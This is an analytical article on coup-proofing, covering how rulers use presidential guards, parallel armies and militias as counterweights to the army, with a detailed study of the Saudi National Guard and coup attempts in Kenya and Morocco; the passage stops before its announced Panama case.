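# Presidential guards, parallel armies and militias as defences against coups

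## Coups, coup-proofing and what counts as a counterweight

Many rulers keep presidential guards, parallel armies and militias outside the regular army, partly so that somebody will fight for them if soldiers try to overthrow them. A state needs an army for its defence, but an army that can stop an invader can also seize power. Authoritarian rulers are particularly at risk, since elections seldom remove them and their own officers often do. Powell's *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* (2014) cites work by the political scientist Milan Svolik showing that over two-thirds of authoritarian regimes ended through a coup. Elected governments face a lower risk. LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, written by a group of graduate students, reports that more than 90% of coups took place in countries that were not democracies.

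Political scientists use "coup-proofing" for everything a ruler does to make a coup less likely to happen or to succeed. Counterbalancing is a form of coup-proofing that uses other armed forces to check the regular army. Such a force is a counterweight if it is outside the army's chain of command and is stationed where it can fight a coup.

### What counts as a coup attempt

Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022), in *Forum*, trace the word "coup" to the French scholar Gabriel Naudé, who in 1639 used it for a drastic and lawless act by a prince in defence of the state. After the French Revolution, writers also began to apply it to attacks on rulers. During the Cold War, when soldiers were taking power across much of Africa, Asia, the Middle East and Latin America, many scholars restricted it to actions by the armed forces.

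The definition usually used today is a little wider. A coup attempt is an illegal, overt move by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to remove the sitting ruler. This wording follows Powell and Thyne (2011), *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, whose list of coups underlies most statistical work on the subject. Because the target must be the ruler, a revolt by Nepalese police over their food rations was only a mutiny. The people who act must also come from inside the state, which excludes Idi Amin's fall in Uganda in 1979, when the Tanzanian army drove him out. The overthrow of Mohammad Mosaddegh in Iran in 1953 still counts because Iranians carried it out, with CIA backing. The requirement of illegality excludes political pressure, such as a Thai general's blunt advice to the prime minister in 2008 to step down.

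Powell and Thyne also require an attempt to be overt. They exclude plots and rumours, partly because journalists often miss them and partly because governments invent them to justify arrests. They also exclude self-coups, in which a sitting ruler breaks the constitution to gain more power. They code an attempt as successful if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. They admit that a week is somewhat arbitrary, but it sensibly classes as failures cases like the Soviet coup of August 1991, in which the plotters removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days before losing.

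### The stages of a coup

A coup begins as a plot among a few people, usually soldiers. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026) found in *Coup leaders* that soldiers led most coups between 1950 and 2020 and that high-ranking officers were the largest group among the leaders. Plotters want more allies, but every officer they approach may report them. If they can coordinate widely beforehand, they may not need to move troops and can just announce that they have taken power, as the political scientist Erica De Bruin points out in a passage that opens The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*.

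In most coups, a small force first tries to seize the ruler, and other detachments go for the broadcasting stations, the airport, and the bridges and junctions that control entry to the capital. The rebels at this point are nearly always a small part of the army. In Edward Luttwak's 1968 definition, which Powell and colleagues reprint, plotters infiltrate a small but critical segment of the state and use it to cut the government off from the rest of it.

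In the hours that follow, commanders who had no part in the plot must decide, on poor information, whether to join it, fight it or stay in barracks. In Mali in August 2020, rebel soldiers captured President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta and had him read his resignation on television, which left officers who were still undecided with little to defend.

In the last stage, consolidation, the new rulers name a government, win over or disarm the units that held back, and try to keep power, which the plotters who detained Gorbachev in 1991 failed to do. A civilian can start a coup but fail earlier, when military units choose sides. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, failed this way in 1962 because he could not win enough support in the army.

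### How often coups happen and succeed

Powell and Thyne started from 2,141 candidate events in 14 earlier lists. They discarded 167 because nobody had openly tried to take power and another 153 because the fighting came from rebels with no foothold in the government. Their final list has 457 attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010, of which 227, or 49.7%, succeeded. Africa had 169 attempts, the Americas 145, the Middle East 72, Asia 59 and Europe 12. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s, with 12 successful coups in 1963 and another 12 in 1966. They became rarer afterwards, although 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded.

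Later versions of the same data give similar figures. *Coups and regimes* counts 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 (49.9%) succeeded, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival* dates those 245 successes to the years 1950 to 2024. If the coding of the earlier decades stayed the same, there were 34 attempts in the 14 years after 2010, or between two and three a year, compared with an average of seven or eight a year before that.

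Those 14 years include most of a new wave. Hamilton College, where De Bruin teaches, reported 11 attempts in Africa alone between 2019 and February 2022. De Bruin (2021) listed attempts that year in Mali, Niger, Guinea, Chad, Sudan and Myanmar, and soldiers removed the presidents of Niger and Gabon in the summer of 2023. The wave continued into 2026, when Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger on 29 August to their data. They also announced substantial revisions to the whole list, so the totals through 2024 are likely to change. Other lists use different criteria. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois, for example, also records conspiracies that the authorities broke up before anyone acted.

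The 491 attempts fall in a little over 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), which makes a rate of about 4%. Averages hide a great deal here, since Bolivia had 23 attempts, Argentina 20 and Sudan 17, while about half the world's countries have had none. Still, the two base rates together give a useful sum. A ruler's yearly risk of losing power to a coup is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds:

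0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, or about 2% a year.

Coup-proofing can lower either the number of coup attempts or their chance of success. A measure that halves the chance of success but doubles the number of attempts leaves the ruler no safer, so researchers on counterbalancing study attempts and outcomes separately. The even odds apply only to attempted coups, and officers who expect to fail mostly don't attempt one.

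### Three garrisons and a radio

A few hundred soldiers can take over a state whose army numbers tens of thousands, in large part because of a coordination problem. Each unit wants to be on the winning side, so it acts on its guess about what the others will do.

Suppose rebels have seized the radio station in the capital and announce on air that the army is with them. Three garrisons outside the city hear the broadcast. Their commanders cannot reach one another, and each must publicly side with the rebels or the president. Whichever side gets at least two garrisons wins. The commanders care only about being on the winning side, because the losers face prison or execution.

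Suppose one commander believes that each of the other two will join the rebels with probability *p*, independently of the other. A commander who joins the rebels ends up on the winning side unless both of the others stay loyal, a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)². A commander who stays loyal ends up on the winning side unless both of the others rebel, a probability of 1 − *p*². Joining therefore gives the better chance of being on the winning side whenever *p* is above one half. At *p* = 0.4, the chance is 84% for a loyal commander and 64% for a rebel. At *p* = 0.6, these figures are reversed.

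So a broadcast that raises each commander's guess from 0.4 to 0.6 brings all three garrisons over to the rebels, even though it adds no troops to their side and changes nobody's opinion of the president. It works better than three private telephone calls because each commander knows that the other two are also listening. If loyalty to the president is in itself worth *b* to a commander, and being on the winning side is worth 1, the threshold for defecting rises from 0.5 to (1 + *b*)/2. With *b* at 0.2, the commander defects only once *p* passes 0.6. A fairly loyal army can therefore still desert a ruler if its officers become convinced that everyone else is deserting.

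In practice, commanders can also do nothing, and many do. After rebels arrested Donald Reid Cabral, the head of the Dominican government, in April 1965, most of the country's forces stayed passive. Waiting tends to favour whoever already holds the capital.

Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* is the best-known treatment of coups as coordination games, and The Strategy Bridge treats De Bruin's work as partly an extension of it. Economists have recently tried to estimate such games from data on many countries. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) breaks coup activity down into the benefits of taking part in a successful coup, the strength of the regime, and the quality of potential participants' information. In the garrison example, these correspond to the value of being among the winners, the number of garrisons the rebels need, and how well each commander can judge *p*.

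### Other ways to keep an army loyal

Most rulers who use counterbalancing also use other methods. In a purge, the ruler dismisses or jails suspect officers, as Recep Tayyip Erdoğan did in Turkey after the failed coup of 2016. High pay and generous military budgets give officers a stake in the regime, but according to an LSE publication, the money tends to run out in a downturn, just when the army's grievances are at their worst. Rotation moves commanders between posts before they can build a personal following. Ethnic recruitment fills sensitive commands with the ruler's own kin, sect or region, on the theory that these officers would fall with the ruler. Spying on officers catches plots early. Mehrl and Choulis (2023), in *Secret Police Organizations and State Repression*, describe secret police that answer directly to the leadership, including the East German Stasi, which had informers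 in the ministries and the military.

All of these methods aim to make officers less willing to rebel or less able to organise a rebellion. Counterbalancing also prepares for a rebellion that happens anyway. It confronts the rebels with armed people who were never part of the army's chain of command or friendships, and who have reason to doubt that the plotters would spare them afterwards (the commitment problem).

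### Kinds of counterweight

A presidential guard, which some countries call a republican, imperial or palace guard, answers directly to the ruler it protects. Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, created one in the 1960s. A gendarmerie is a police force organised and armed like soldiers. Siaka Stevens built a force of this kind in Sierra Leone after he came to power in 1968. Militias have part-time or irregular members and often belong to a party, tribe or movement, like the popular militia of Modibo Keïta, president of Mali until 1968. A full parallel army has heavy weapons and its own command structure. Iran's Revolutionary Guards, for example, have separate ground, air and naval forces. Some rulers hire foreign fighters for protection, as President Faustin-Archange Touadéra of the Central African Republic did with the Russian company Wagner.

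Böhmelt and Clayton (2016), in *Auxiliary Force Structure*, argue that paramilitary forces take more time and a stronger bureaucracy to build than pro-government militias, and that governments bear more responsibility for what paramilitaries do. A weak government that needs a force quickly will therefore find a militia easier to raise. The two types can also overlap. Sudan's Rapid Support Forces grew out of tribal militias and became almost a second army.

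De Bruin's list of counterweights includes secret police. That makes sense where the agency has armed units, because informers and interrogators alone can uncover a plot but cannot retake a radio station that the plotters have seized.

A force needs more than a separate name and uniform to count as a counterweight. In an interview published by Hamilton College, *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin gives two tests. The force must report to the regime independently of the military chain of command, for example through the interior ministry or directly to the executive, because otherwise a rebellious general can order it to stand down. It must also have access to the centres of power that a coup would target, or it will arrive after other units have decided what to do. The same tests guided her work on the State Security Forces dataset, which *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin,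 2021) presents.

The foot guards at Buckingham Palace are posted close to the sovereign and the prime minister's office, but they do not count as a counterweight because they are regular infantry under British army command. India's Border Security Force is independent of the army, since it answers to the home ministry, and it is larger than many national armies. It does not count either, because most of its battalions guard the borders with Pakistan and Bangladesh, hundreds of kilometres from New Delhi.

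A force that passes both tests is able to fight a coup, but it may not do so. A force strong enough to protect the ruler is also strong enough to remove the ruler, which scholars call the guardianship dilemma. The Dominican Republic's National Police was meant to offset the army, but when the army rebelled in 1965, some of the police joined the rebels and others took off their uniforms and disappeared into the crowd.

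## How rulers build a loyal force: the Saudi National Guard

Whether a counterweight fights during a coup depends largely on decisions the ruler made years before about whom to recruit, who should command them, and what they would lose if the ruler fell. The Saudi royal family has been making such decisions for about a century. Its National Guard, a land force separate from the army, grew out of the oldest parallel army in the Middle East.

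### Five elements of coup-proofing

James Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, asked why the governments of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria had become so hard to overthrow from within. Their durability was surprising because Arab states had experienced 55 coup attempts between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half had succeeded.

Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, found five practices common to the three governments. They filled the posts that matter most in a coup with relatives, fellow tribesmen or members of the same sect, and opened other state posts to a wider public. They built a second military beside the regular one. They ran several security agencies with overlapping duties, which watched the army and one another and had their own channels to the ruler. They trained regular officers well in technical skills. They also funded all of these measures.

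In June 1973, Iraq's only security chief, Nazim Kzar, came close to taking power. The government responded by creating more agencies with overlapping duties, and it kept reshuffling them.

Quinlivan argues that training the army's officers helps prevent coups because skilled officers plan a coup as they would any other operation. They assume that the parallel force will fight, work out how many units they need to beat it, and so have to bring in more conspirators, any of whom may reveal the plot. This is plausible for careful officers, but he offers no cases to support it. Many coups succeed through bluff and control of a radio station, and training does little to stop an officer willing to gamble on that.

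His standard for the second military is stricter than De Bruin's, which counts police and militias. The force must be able to fight disloyal units around the palace and other critical points, carry weapons like the army's, report to the ruler without going through the defence ministry, and believe that it can hold its own. Otherwise army officers will disregard it. It need not be as large as the army or able to win a civil war. Iraq's Republican Guard, Syria's Defense Companies and the Saudi Guard's mechanised brigades all met this standard.

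### Whom to recruit

A ruler might like to fill the whole force with relatives, but there are rarely enough of them. Quinlivan puts the al-Saud family at 0.2% of the Saudi population, or two people in every thousand. Men aged 20 to 39 made up 14.4% of Saudis, so if every al-Saud man of that age had enlisted, the family would have supplied

2 × 0.144 ≈ 0.3 men per 1,000 inhabitants.

The United States has slightly more than 2 uniformed police officers per 1,000 people, while the conflict in Northern Ireland required about 20 members of the security forces per 1,000. Syria's Alawites, the sect of its ruling family, were 12% of the population and could have supplied nearly 14 per 1,000 people. The al-Saud, by contrast, had to find outsiders who would fight for them.

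Saudi rulers found loyal recruits for the National Guard among the Bedouin tribes. Ibn Saud, the founder of the kingdom, retook Riyadh with about sixty men and then conquered much of Arabia. His army combined tribesmen from the Nejd, the central region, with levies from the towns and the Ikhwan, a brotherhood of strictly religious Bedouin fighters. The Ikhwan wanted to keep raiding rival tribes across the new borders, and in 1929 they revolted. Ibn Saud defeated them with the help of the tribes that stayed loyal. According to Quinlivan, those tribes still supplied the Guard's recruits seventy years later, while the regular army recruited heavily from the Hejaz, the western region that Ibn Saud had conquered.

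StrategyPage's *The White Army* (2009) traces the Guard directly to the Ikhwan, the Bedouin fighters who revolted against the king. Quinlivan's account explains the recruiting better, because the revolt had shown the king which tribes would fight for him against other Bedouin. Recruiting from those tribes left the Guard and the army with different home regions and few family ties between them, which makes it harder for a plotter in one force to find allies in the other. The Guard's infantry battalions also served under their own tribal leaders.

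Recruitment by tribe cannot screen out every enemy, because a shared tribal background does not protect against religious grievances. Juhayman al-Otaibi, who had such a grievance, served in the Guard before leading the attack on the Grand Mosque in Mecca in November 1979 (Arab News, *The air was heavy with fear*, 2019). The siege lasted two weeks and left hundreds dead.

### Who commands

In 1954, a year after Ibn Saud's death, the government turned the office that managed the tribal fighters into the National Guard, at first a modest force with light weapons. According to RANE's *Saudi Arabia a New National Guard for a New King* (2015), this changed in the early 1960s, when the royal family had watched officers seize power across the Arab world and begun to doubt its own officers. The family decided to make the Guard wholly loyal and as strong as the army. In 1962 it gave command of the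 Guard to Prince Abdullah, one of Ibn Saud's sons.

Gaub (2016), in *Civil-military relations in the MENA*, lists a coup in neighbouring North Yemen in September 1962 and a coup attempt in Saudi Arabia the following month.

Because the Guard has a separate commander, a rebellious general in the defence ministry cannot order it to stay in barracks. Appointing a prince was meant to address the guardianship dilemma, since a son of the founder would lose everything if officers abolished the monarchy. He might still gain if only the king fell, and the family long accepted that risk. Abdullah kept the command until 2010, five years after he became king, and his son Miteb succeeded him. The family thus gave up the safeguard of rotating commanders. In 2013 the Guard became a ministry with Miteb as its minister, which gave it the same formal status as the defence ministry.

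### Who pays

The Guard has had its own budget since it was founded, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *History of the Saudi National Guard* (2006). A separate budget prevents a defence minister from cutting off the Guard's funds before a coup, and it lets the ruler pay whole tribes as well as individual soldiers.

King Saud, who succeeded Ibn Saud, paid the tribes huge sums for their acquiescence and their recruits, according to an introduction to American diplomatic records published by LexisNexis. His spending outran the kingdom's revenues. Later kings had far more oil money. Quinlivan describes the Guard as the most visible channel for a subsidy that let Bedouin families stay in their home areas while their men served in units formed from their own tribes.

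The Guard's benefits extend well beyond the soldiers' pay. Partrick (2018), in *Saudi Defense and Security Reform*, put the Guard at about 100,000 people but its patronage network at far more, because it also provides health care and other services to their families. StrategyPage's *The Saudi Arabian Armed Forces* (2023) adds that a Saudi who needs a favour from the king is much more likely to get it if he has served in the Guard. In the garrison example, these benefits raise *b*, the value that a commander places on staying loyal, because he may lose his family's health care if he lets the monarchy fall.

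### What weapons, and how many soldiers

Army officers can ignore a guard that has only rifles, but one with the best tanks in the country could take over. The Saudis therefore gave the Guard armoured vehicles and kept the best equipment with the army's frontline units. Quinlivan notes that Iraq and Syria instead sent new weapons to their parallel forces first.

American help made the heavier Guard possible. In the early 1970s the US ambassador, Nicholas Thacher, discussed a programme to expand it with Prince Abdullah. There had been earlier delays because King Faisal was reluctant to give the modernisation contract to Raytheon, an American arms company, according to a summary in *Saudi Arabia*, a State Department collection of diplomatic papers. Another American contractor, Vinnell, took on the training in 1975. Using foreign instructors has a political advantage, because guardsmen do not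 have to train under the army officers they may one day have to fight. The Guard also has its own command and staff college for its officers.

In 1998 the army had nine brigades (three armoured, five mechanised and one airborne) and the Guard had eight (three mechanised and five infantry), so the army was a good deal stronger than its lead of one brigade suggests. In 2009 StrategyPage counted 75,000 guardsmen among about 200,000 Saudi troops of all kinds, with another 24 battalions in reserve. Partrick's figure for the Guard in 2018 is a third higher. The two estimates may not count the same people, so they are weak evidence that the Guard grew, but its equipment had clearly changed. By 2018 it had five brigades with armoured vehicles and three air brigades, whose aircraft included Apache attack helicopters, and Partrick judged it more capable than the army.

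### Where to base it

The basing plan dates from the 1970s. After a defence survey in 1974, the government decided to put the army in new military cities near the borders, along the likely invasion routes. After a separate survey, it placed Guard units at Hufuf, near the oil installations of the Eastern Province, and most of the other large units in the tribal areas around the capital. With garrisons at Riyadh, Jeddah and Ha'il, the Guard stood between the capital and the army.

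Stationing the army far from Riyadh gives the ruler time during a coup. A brigade on the frontier can declare its support for the rebels by radio, but it has to drive past the Guard to help them, and the rebels in Riyadh would meanwhile face Guard units already there. Other commanders know this when they guess which side will win. Border postings also suit the army's official task, so its officers can accept them without feeling insulted.

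Ground bases are less useful against disloyal pilots. According to Quinlivan, the Saudis often restricted fuel for air force training flights, which limited how far such a pilot could fly.

### Who watches it

The Guard also needed watching, because it had its own money, weapons and bases near the capital. In the 1990s the interior ministry did much of this. It had the secret police, a counterterrorist unit, a frontier force of more than 10,000 men and a secretive body of fighters descended from Ibn Saud's original followers. The Guard also had internal security duties, so the king did not depend on the ministry alone for protection or information.

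The best-known Saudi plot, a 1969 plan by senior air force officers to overthrow King Faisal, failed at this stage. Wikipedia's *1969 Saudi Arabian coup d'état attempt* reports that Faisal had hundreds of officers arrested, including some generals, possibly after a tip from an American intelligence agency. It also mentions an earlier attempt against him in 1966. Gaub includes June 1969 in her list of coups, but a plot that ends in arrests before anyone acts is not a coup attempt under Powell and Thyne's definition.

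Surveillance stopped the officers of 1969, and the Guard did not have to fight them. The Guard's existence may have forced them to plan more carefully and recruit more people, as Quinlivan's theory suggests, but nothing known about the plot shows that it did.

### Princes against princes

For decades the Guard also protected members of the royal family from one another. In practice, a different branch of the family controlled each of the three large armed forces. Prince Sultan ran the defence ministry and the army, Prince Nayef the interior ministry and its forces, and Abdullah the Guard. Their sons expected to inherit these posts, and some did.

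A prince who used his own force to seize the throne would have faced the other two. The arrangement could still have failed if two of them had combined, which was a real possibility because Sultan and Nayef were two of seven full brothers, who also included two future kings, Fahd and Salman. Abdullah had a different mother. His command of the Guard therefore kept the seven brothers from taking over the whole state by force, and it gave the other princes a reason to leave him in place.

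*A Fourth Saudi State* (Steinberg, 2026) describes how, under this balance, a dozen or more senior princes made the main decisions by consensus after Faisal's death in 1975. Government was slow, and by the 2000s some of the princes were too old or ill to do much governing, but no one could easily remove a rival who had an army.

Mohammed bin Salman, King Salman's son, ended the balance in under three years. He became defence minister in January 2015. In June 2017 he forced out his cousin Mohammed bin Nayef, the crown prince and interior minister, and became crown prince himself. A new Presidency of State Security, under the royal court, then took over the interior ministry's special forces and domestic intelligence service. Miteb remained, and Riedel (2017) described him in *High stakes as Saudi crown prince tries to remove opponents* as a potentially powerful rival.

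On 4 November 2017 a royal decree dismissed Miteb and put Khaled bin Ayyaf al-Muqrin, a minor royal who had once commanded one of the Guard's battalions, in charge of the force. The authorities detained Miteb, about a dozen other princes and some 200 businessmen, officials and officers in what they called a campaign against corruption. Miteb reportedly paid the state $1 billion before his release.

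The Guard accepted the change. Six months later, Partrick found that its top commanders and Miteb's civilian administrator were still in their posts, although some middle-ranking officers seemed to have left. One branch of the family had run the Guard for more than half a century without turning it into a private army that would resist the king's decree. The guardsmen may have been more loyal to the throne, which paid them, than to Abdullah's line. The arrests may also have been so quick that nobody was left to rally them.

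### The Guard since 2017

In the NATO Defense College Foundation's *Saudi Arabia* (2017), Eleonora Ardemagni argued that the Guard had stopped being a counterweight to the army when Miteb lost his post, and that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman might place it under the defence ministry. But Partrick thought the crown prince had good reason to leave it separate. Like earlier Saudi leaders, the prince feared a coup if too many soldiers were under arms, and a separate Guard would be useful if a threat to his authority came from within. He may also have been wary of pushing a privileged tribal force too far while some of its members still felt loyal to Abdullah's family.

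So far Partrick has been right about the organisation. Prince Abdullah bin Bandar, a nephew of King Salman, took over the ministry in December 2018. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia reconstitutes Cabinet under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman* (2026) reports that every minister kept his post when the king reconstituted the cabinet in August 2026. The Guard still has its own health service and staff college. Arab News' *Saudi minister outlines military localization drive in lecture at National Guard college* (2026) reports that the head of the state arms-industry authority lectured at the college in October 2026.

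The Guard still meets De Bruin's two criteria. It reports outside the army's chain of command and has bases near the centres of power, so a general who rebelled would still have to contend with it. But it no longer lets one prince check another, because the Guard, the defence ministry and the interior ministry all answer to the crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. Steinberg concludes that since November 2017 no rival prince has been able to use a power base of his own to stage a coup. This also means that no other prince has an armed force with which to restrain the crown prince.

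The crown prince has continued to treat his relatives as a danger. In March 2020 he had Mohammed bin Nayef arrested again, together with the king's brother Ahmad, and the government reportedly accused both of attempting a coup. Other accounts say they had only criticised the crown prince within the family.

### What can one country show?

Saudi Arabia has never had a successful military coup. Quinlivan treats the survival of the three governments he studied as the essential proof that their coup-proofing worked. But he chose them because they had survived, so his sample leaves out rulers who took the same precautions and fell.

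Luck could account for part of the Saudi record. At the worldwide average risk of about 2% a year, the chance of getting through the 72 years from 1954 to 2026 without a successful coup is

0.98⁷² ≈ 0.23,

or nearly one in four. An authoritarian state in a region full of coups probably faced a higher risk. At 5% a year the chance falls to about 2.5%, and then it becomes hard to believe that nothing was protecting the monarchy. The sum cannot identify what that was.

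Oil money may explain why Gaub lists no Saudi coup attempt between 1969 and 2016. It let the government pay officers, tribes and ordinary citizens well enough that few had much to gain from a revolt. Yet Libya was also an oil-exporting monarchy, and its officers overthrew the king in September 1969, three months after the Saudi arrests. The effects of oil money and the Guard are also hard to separate, because oil paid for the Guard, and the oil boom, the American training and the new bases all arrived in the 1970s.

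Family rule is the other main rival explanation for the monarchy's survival. A plotter who captures a Saudi king still faces the brothers and nephews who run ministries and provinces, whereas capturing a president may be enough to take the government. The family could also replace a failing king itself, as it did in 1964 when it deposed Saud in favour of Faisal, which gave officers one less reason to act. But members of the ruling family can also stage coups, as they did in two small oil monarchies, Oman in 1970 and Qatar in 1972 and 1995. The division of the Saudi forces among princes guarded against this danger.

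Syria is the best evidence that coup-proofing can work without a dynasty or great oil wealth. Quinlivan counts fifteen successful coups there between 1949 and 1970. Then Hafez al-Assad, an air force officer with much less money than the Saudis, built parallel forces and rival security agencies, and no coup succeeded in the rest of the century. Assad also packed the officer corps with Alawites, so even Syria is better evidence for the whole set of measures than for parallel forces alone.

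The events of 2017 offer a partial test of whether Saudi Arabia needed the balance among its princes to prevent coups, because they ended that balance but left the oil, the royal family and the separate Guard in place. No coup has succeeded since, but this is weak evidence, because a country at average risk has an 83% chance of going nine years without a successful coup.

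## How a second armed force stops a coup in progress

A counterweight may stop a coup because plotters cannot coordinate with officers they never meet, or because its members fight to avoid being disbanded or demoted by the plotters. The Saudi National Guard's history cannot show which explanation is right, since the Guard has never had to fight a coup. Erica De Bruin tested both explanations against 16 coup attempts and found that resistance by the counterweight explained more than failed coordination.

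### Officers who never meet

Senior officers in the same army can meet without arousing suspicion because meetings are part of their work. Commanders of separate forces seldom meet, according to The Strategy Bridge's review of De Bruin's book. A colonel who wants the presidential guard's help must therefore approach near strangers, any of whom may report the plot.

The risk of exposure grows quickly if plotters must also recruit from a second force. As an invented example, suppose a plot needs three army officers, each with a 10% chance of reporting the approach. The plotters' chance of recruiting undetected is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. If they also need three guard officers, each with a 30% chance of reporting them, that chance falls to 0.73 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.25.

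Plotters can avoid this risk by leaving the guard out of the plot and trying to win it over on the day. But then they must claim its support in public before anyone in it has agreed. De Bruin argues in Good Authority's *Trump wants Venezuela's military to remove its president* that having several forces close to a coup's targets also makes it harder for plotters to control the flow of information. For example, a guard commander with a working radio can tell the garrisons that the president is still free.

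Albrecht and Eibl (2018) also treat counterbalancing as a way to obstruct coordination. Using data from the Middle East and North Africa, they found that it works better against coups by elite officers than against coups by lower-ranking combat officers. This fits the coordination explanation, since generals need the agreement of other senior commanders, while a captain may start a coup with a single company. But the evidence is indirect, and it concerns preventing coups more than defeating those already under way.

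A guard may stay out of a coup because its commander has never met the plotters. But it may then wait in barracks, and plotters can often manage without its help as long as it does not get in their way. Its members need a further reason to fight the coup.

### The commitment problem

Plotters who meet resistance can offer to let the guardsmen keep their pay, ranks and weapons if they stop fighting. Both sides could gain, because the plotters would avoid a battle and the guardsmen would avoid the risk of dying in it.

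A month after the coup, the plotters will control the army and the treasury, and the guard will have given up its best chance to stop them. It will still be an armed force near the palace, led by officers who owe their careers to the deposed ruler, who might use it to return to power. Army officers who resented the guard's budget will want that money. The new rulers will therefore have good reasons to break their promise to the guard, and no court will be able to hold them to it. Guardsmen can foresee this, so they may distrust the offer even if the plotters mean it.

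According to De Bruin, this gives even guardsmen who feel no loyalty to the ruler a reason to fight. Most army units are safer, because the new rulers will need an army and an ordinary infantry battalion can expect to serve them much as before.

Plotters can make their offer more believable by giving the guard's commander a seat in the new government or letting the guard keep its heavy weapons, but neither solves the problem. The commander may do well while the rank and file lose their jobs, and a guard with heavy weapons remains a danger to the new rulers.

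### When a unit should fight

In a review of De Bruin's book, Jerg Gutmann of the University of Hamburg praised its data but would have liked formal notation for the costs, benefits and probabilities. The rule below is a simple illustration and does not come from her work. A unit resists when

*p* × *S* − (1 − *p*) × *L* > *J*.

Here *p* is the chance that the ruler survives if the unit resists, and *S* is what the unit's position under the ruler is worth. *L* is its loss if it resists and is beaten, and *J* is what its position would be worth under the plotters. Rearranging gives the threshold for resistance:

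*p* > (*J* + *L*) / (*S* + *L*).

Let *S* be 10 and *L* be 6 for both an army unit and a guard. The army unit would do nearly as well under the plotters, so its *J* is 8, and it resists only if *p* exceeds 14/16, or 0.875. The guard's members expect to lose their jobs and perhaps be punished, so its *J* is −2 and its threshold is 4/16, or 0.25. If both give the ruler an even chance, only the guard fights.

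Under the same rule, the plotters can get the guard to stand aside with a promise it only partly believes. Suppose they promise to treat guardsmen as well as the army, and guardsmen think there is a probability *q* that the plotters will keep it. The guardsmen's *J* is then 8*q* − 2(1 − *q*), or 10*q* − 2. If the ruler's chances are even, the guard stands aside once *q* passes 0.4.

Threats can also work but may backfire. If the plotters threaten to kill guardsmen who resist, and *L* rises from 6 to 20, the guard's threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.6. But if the threat also convinces guardsmen that surrender is unsafe, and *J* drops to −10, the threshold falls to 0.33.

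The rule assumes that the ruler will fall unless this particular unit fights. If other forces might save the ruler, a unit can hold back and keep its position without risk, which makes waiting more attractive to both guardsmen and soldiers.

### De Bruin's sixteen cases

De Bruin (2018) concluded in *Preventing Coups d'état* that counterbalancing makes coup attempts more likely to fail, mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist. She combined data on many countries with case studies of 16 coup attempts, 12 failed and four successful. In *6+1 Questions* (2021), she pointed out that many earlier studies, like Quinlivan's, had looked mainly at rulers who stayed in power.

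Sixteen cases are too few for reliable percentages, and they may understate the importance of coordination. If plotters give up because they are afraid to approach the guard, there is no coup attempt to count among the 16. This bias is probably limited, because De Bruin found that counterbalancing is not associated with fewer coup attempts.

Resistance can also have causes other than the commitment problem. The Strategy Bridge suggests that personal rapport, including rapport with the ruler, may play a large part. It is hard to tell whether a guardsman fights out of affection for the president or fear for his job, because either motive would lead him to fight the rebels.

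### Kenya, 1 August 1982

De Bruin's book examines Kenya, Morocco and Panama in detail. Kenya's counterweight was the General Service Unit (GSU), a paramilitary police force headquartered on the outskirts of Nairobi. In 1982 junior members of the air force planned a coup for a Sunday when most of the army was on exercises in the north and President Daniel arap Moi was at his farm upcountry. The head of intelligence knew of the plot and asked on the Friday for permission to make arrests, but Moi wanted the military to deal with it on the Monday.

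Shooting broke out at the Embakasi garrison at about 1 a.m. By about 3 a.m. the rebels held the Eastleigh air base, which became their headquarters. Between 6 and 6.30 a.m. they announced on the Voice of Kenya that they had overthrown the government. They expected the whole country to hear them because the station was then Kenya's only electronic medium, according to The Star's *Down memory lane how Moi was almost toppled in 1982* (2024).

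The historian Charles Horsby writes that the rebels had counted on support from other forces, but neither the army nor the GSU joined them. The rebels had also planned to bomb the GSU's headquarters, but later accounts agree that the pilots they forced to fly dropped their bombs over forest. The Christian Science Monitor's *Kenya clears up after failed coup by Air Force* had reported in the week of the coup attempt that planes hit the headquarters.

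During the morning a lieutenant colonel with about 20 soldiers set out to retake Embakasi from nearly 200 armed airmen. The airmen, who had played no part in the coup, surrendered without a shot. The GSU then attacked the garrison, and army helicopters drove the GSU off, as the pilots recall in The Citizen's *Secrets of 1982 coup that shook Kenya*. The GSU had presumably mistaken the loyal soldiers for rebels, which is a danger when two forces have separate commands and the telephone lines have been cut.

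Soldiers recaptured the radio station between 9.30 and 10 a.m., and a broadcast announced that the rebels had lost. Army helicopters then fired rockets at the operations centre at Eastleigh. By 3 p.m. the coup's leader, Senior Private Hezekiah Ochuka, had landed in Tanzania in a military transport plane.

The GSU resisted, but the army, the force that counterbalancing is supposed to protect the ruler from, led the counterattack and did much of the fighting. The rebels were also low-ranking and badly organised, and many were drunk or looting. Without army support they could not hold key sites, as The Star reported in *Amateurish how 1982's attempted coup flopped* (2020). They might well have failed even without the GSU.

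### Morocco and Panama

King Hassan II of Morocco survived coup attempts in two successive summers. On 10 July 1971 about 1,200 cadets from a military school stormed his palace at Skhirat during his birthday reception, on the orders of the school's director, Lieutenant Colonel M'hamed Ababou. About 100 people died. The other main organiser, General Mohamed Medbouh, was inspector general of the Royal Guard, so one of the plotters held a top post in a force meant to stop them.

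Both organisers died that day, and loyal troops defeated the revolt with the help of the Royal Guard and the gendarmerie. Regular soldiers seem to have done most of the fighting. By one count, 20 soldiers and two policemen were killed on the government side, and 66 soldiers, four gendarmes, two policemen and one royal guardsman were injured.

On 16 August 1972 air force fighters attacked the Boeing 727 carrying King Hassan II of Morocco home from France. General Mohamed Oufkir, who had sided with the king the year before, had given the order. Guards on the ground could not protect the king during the flight. He reportedly saved himself by taking the radio and telling the pilots that the tyrant was dead.

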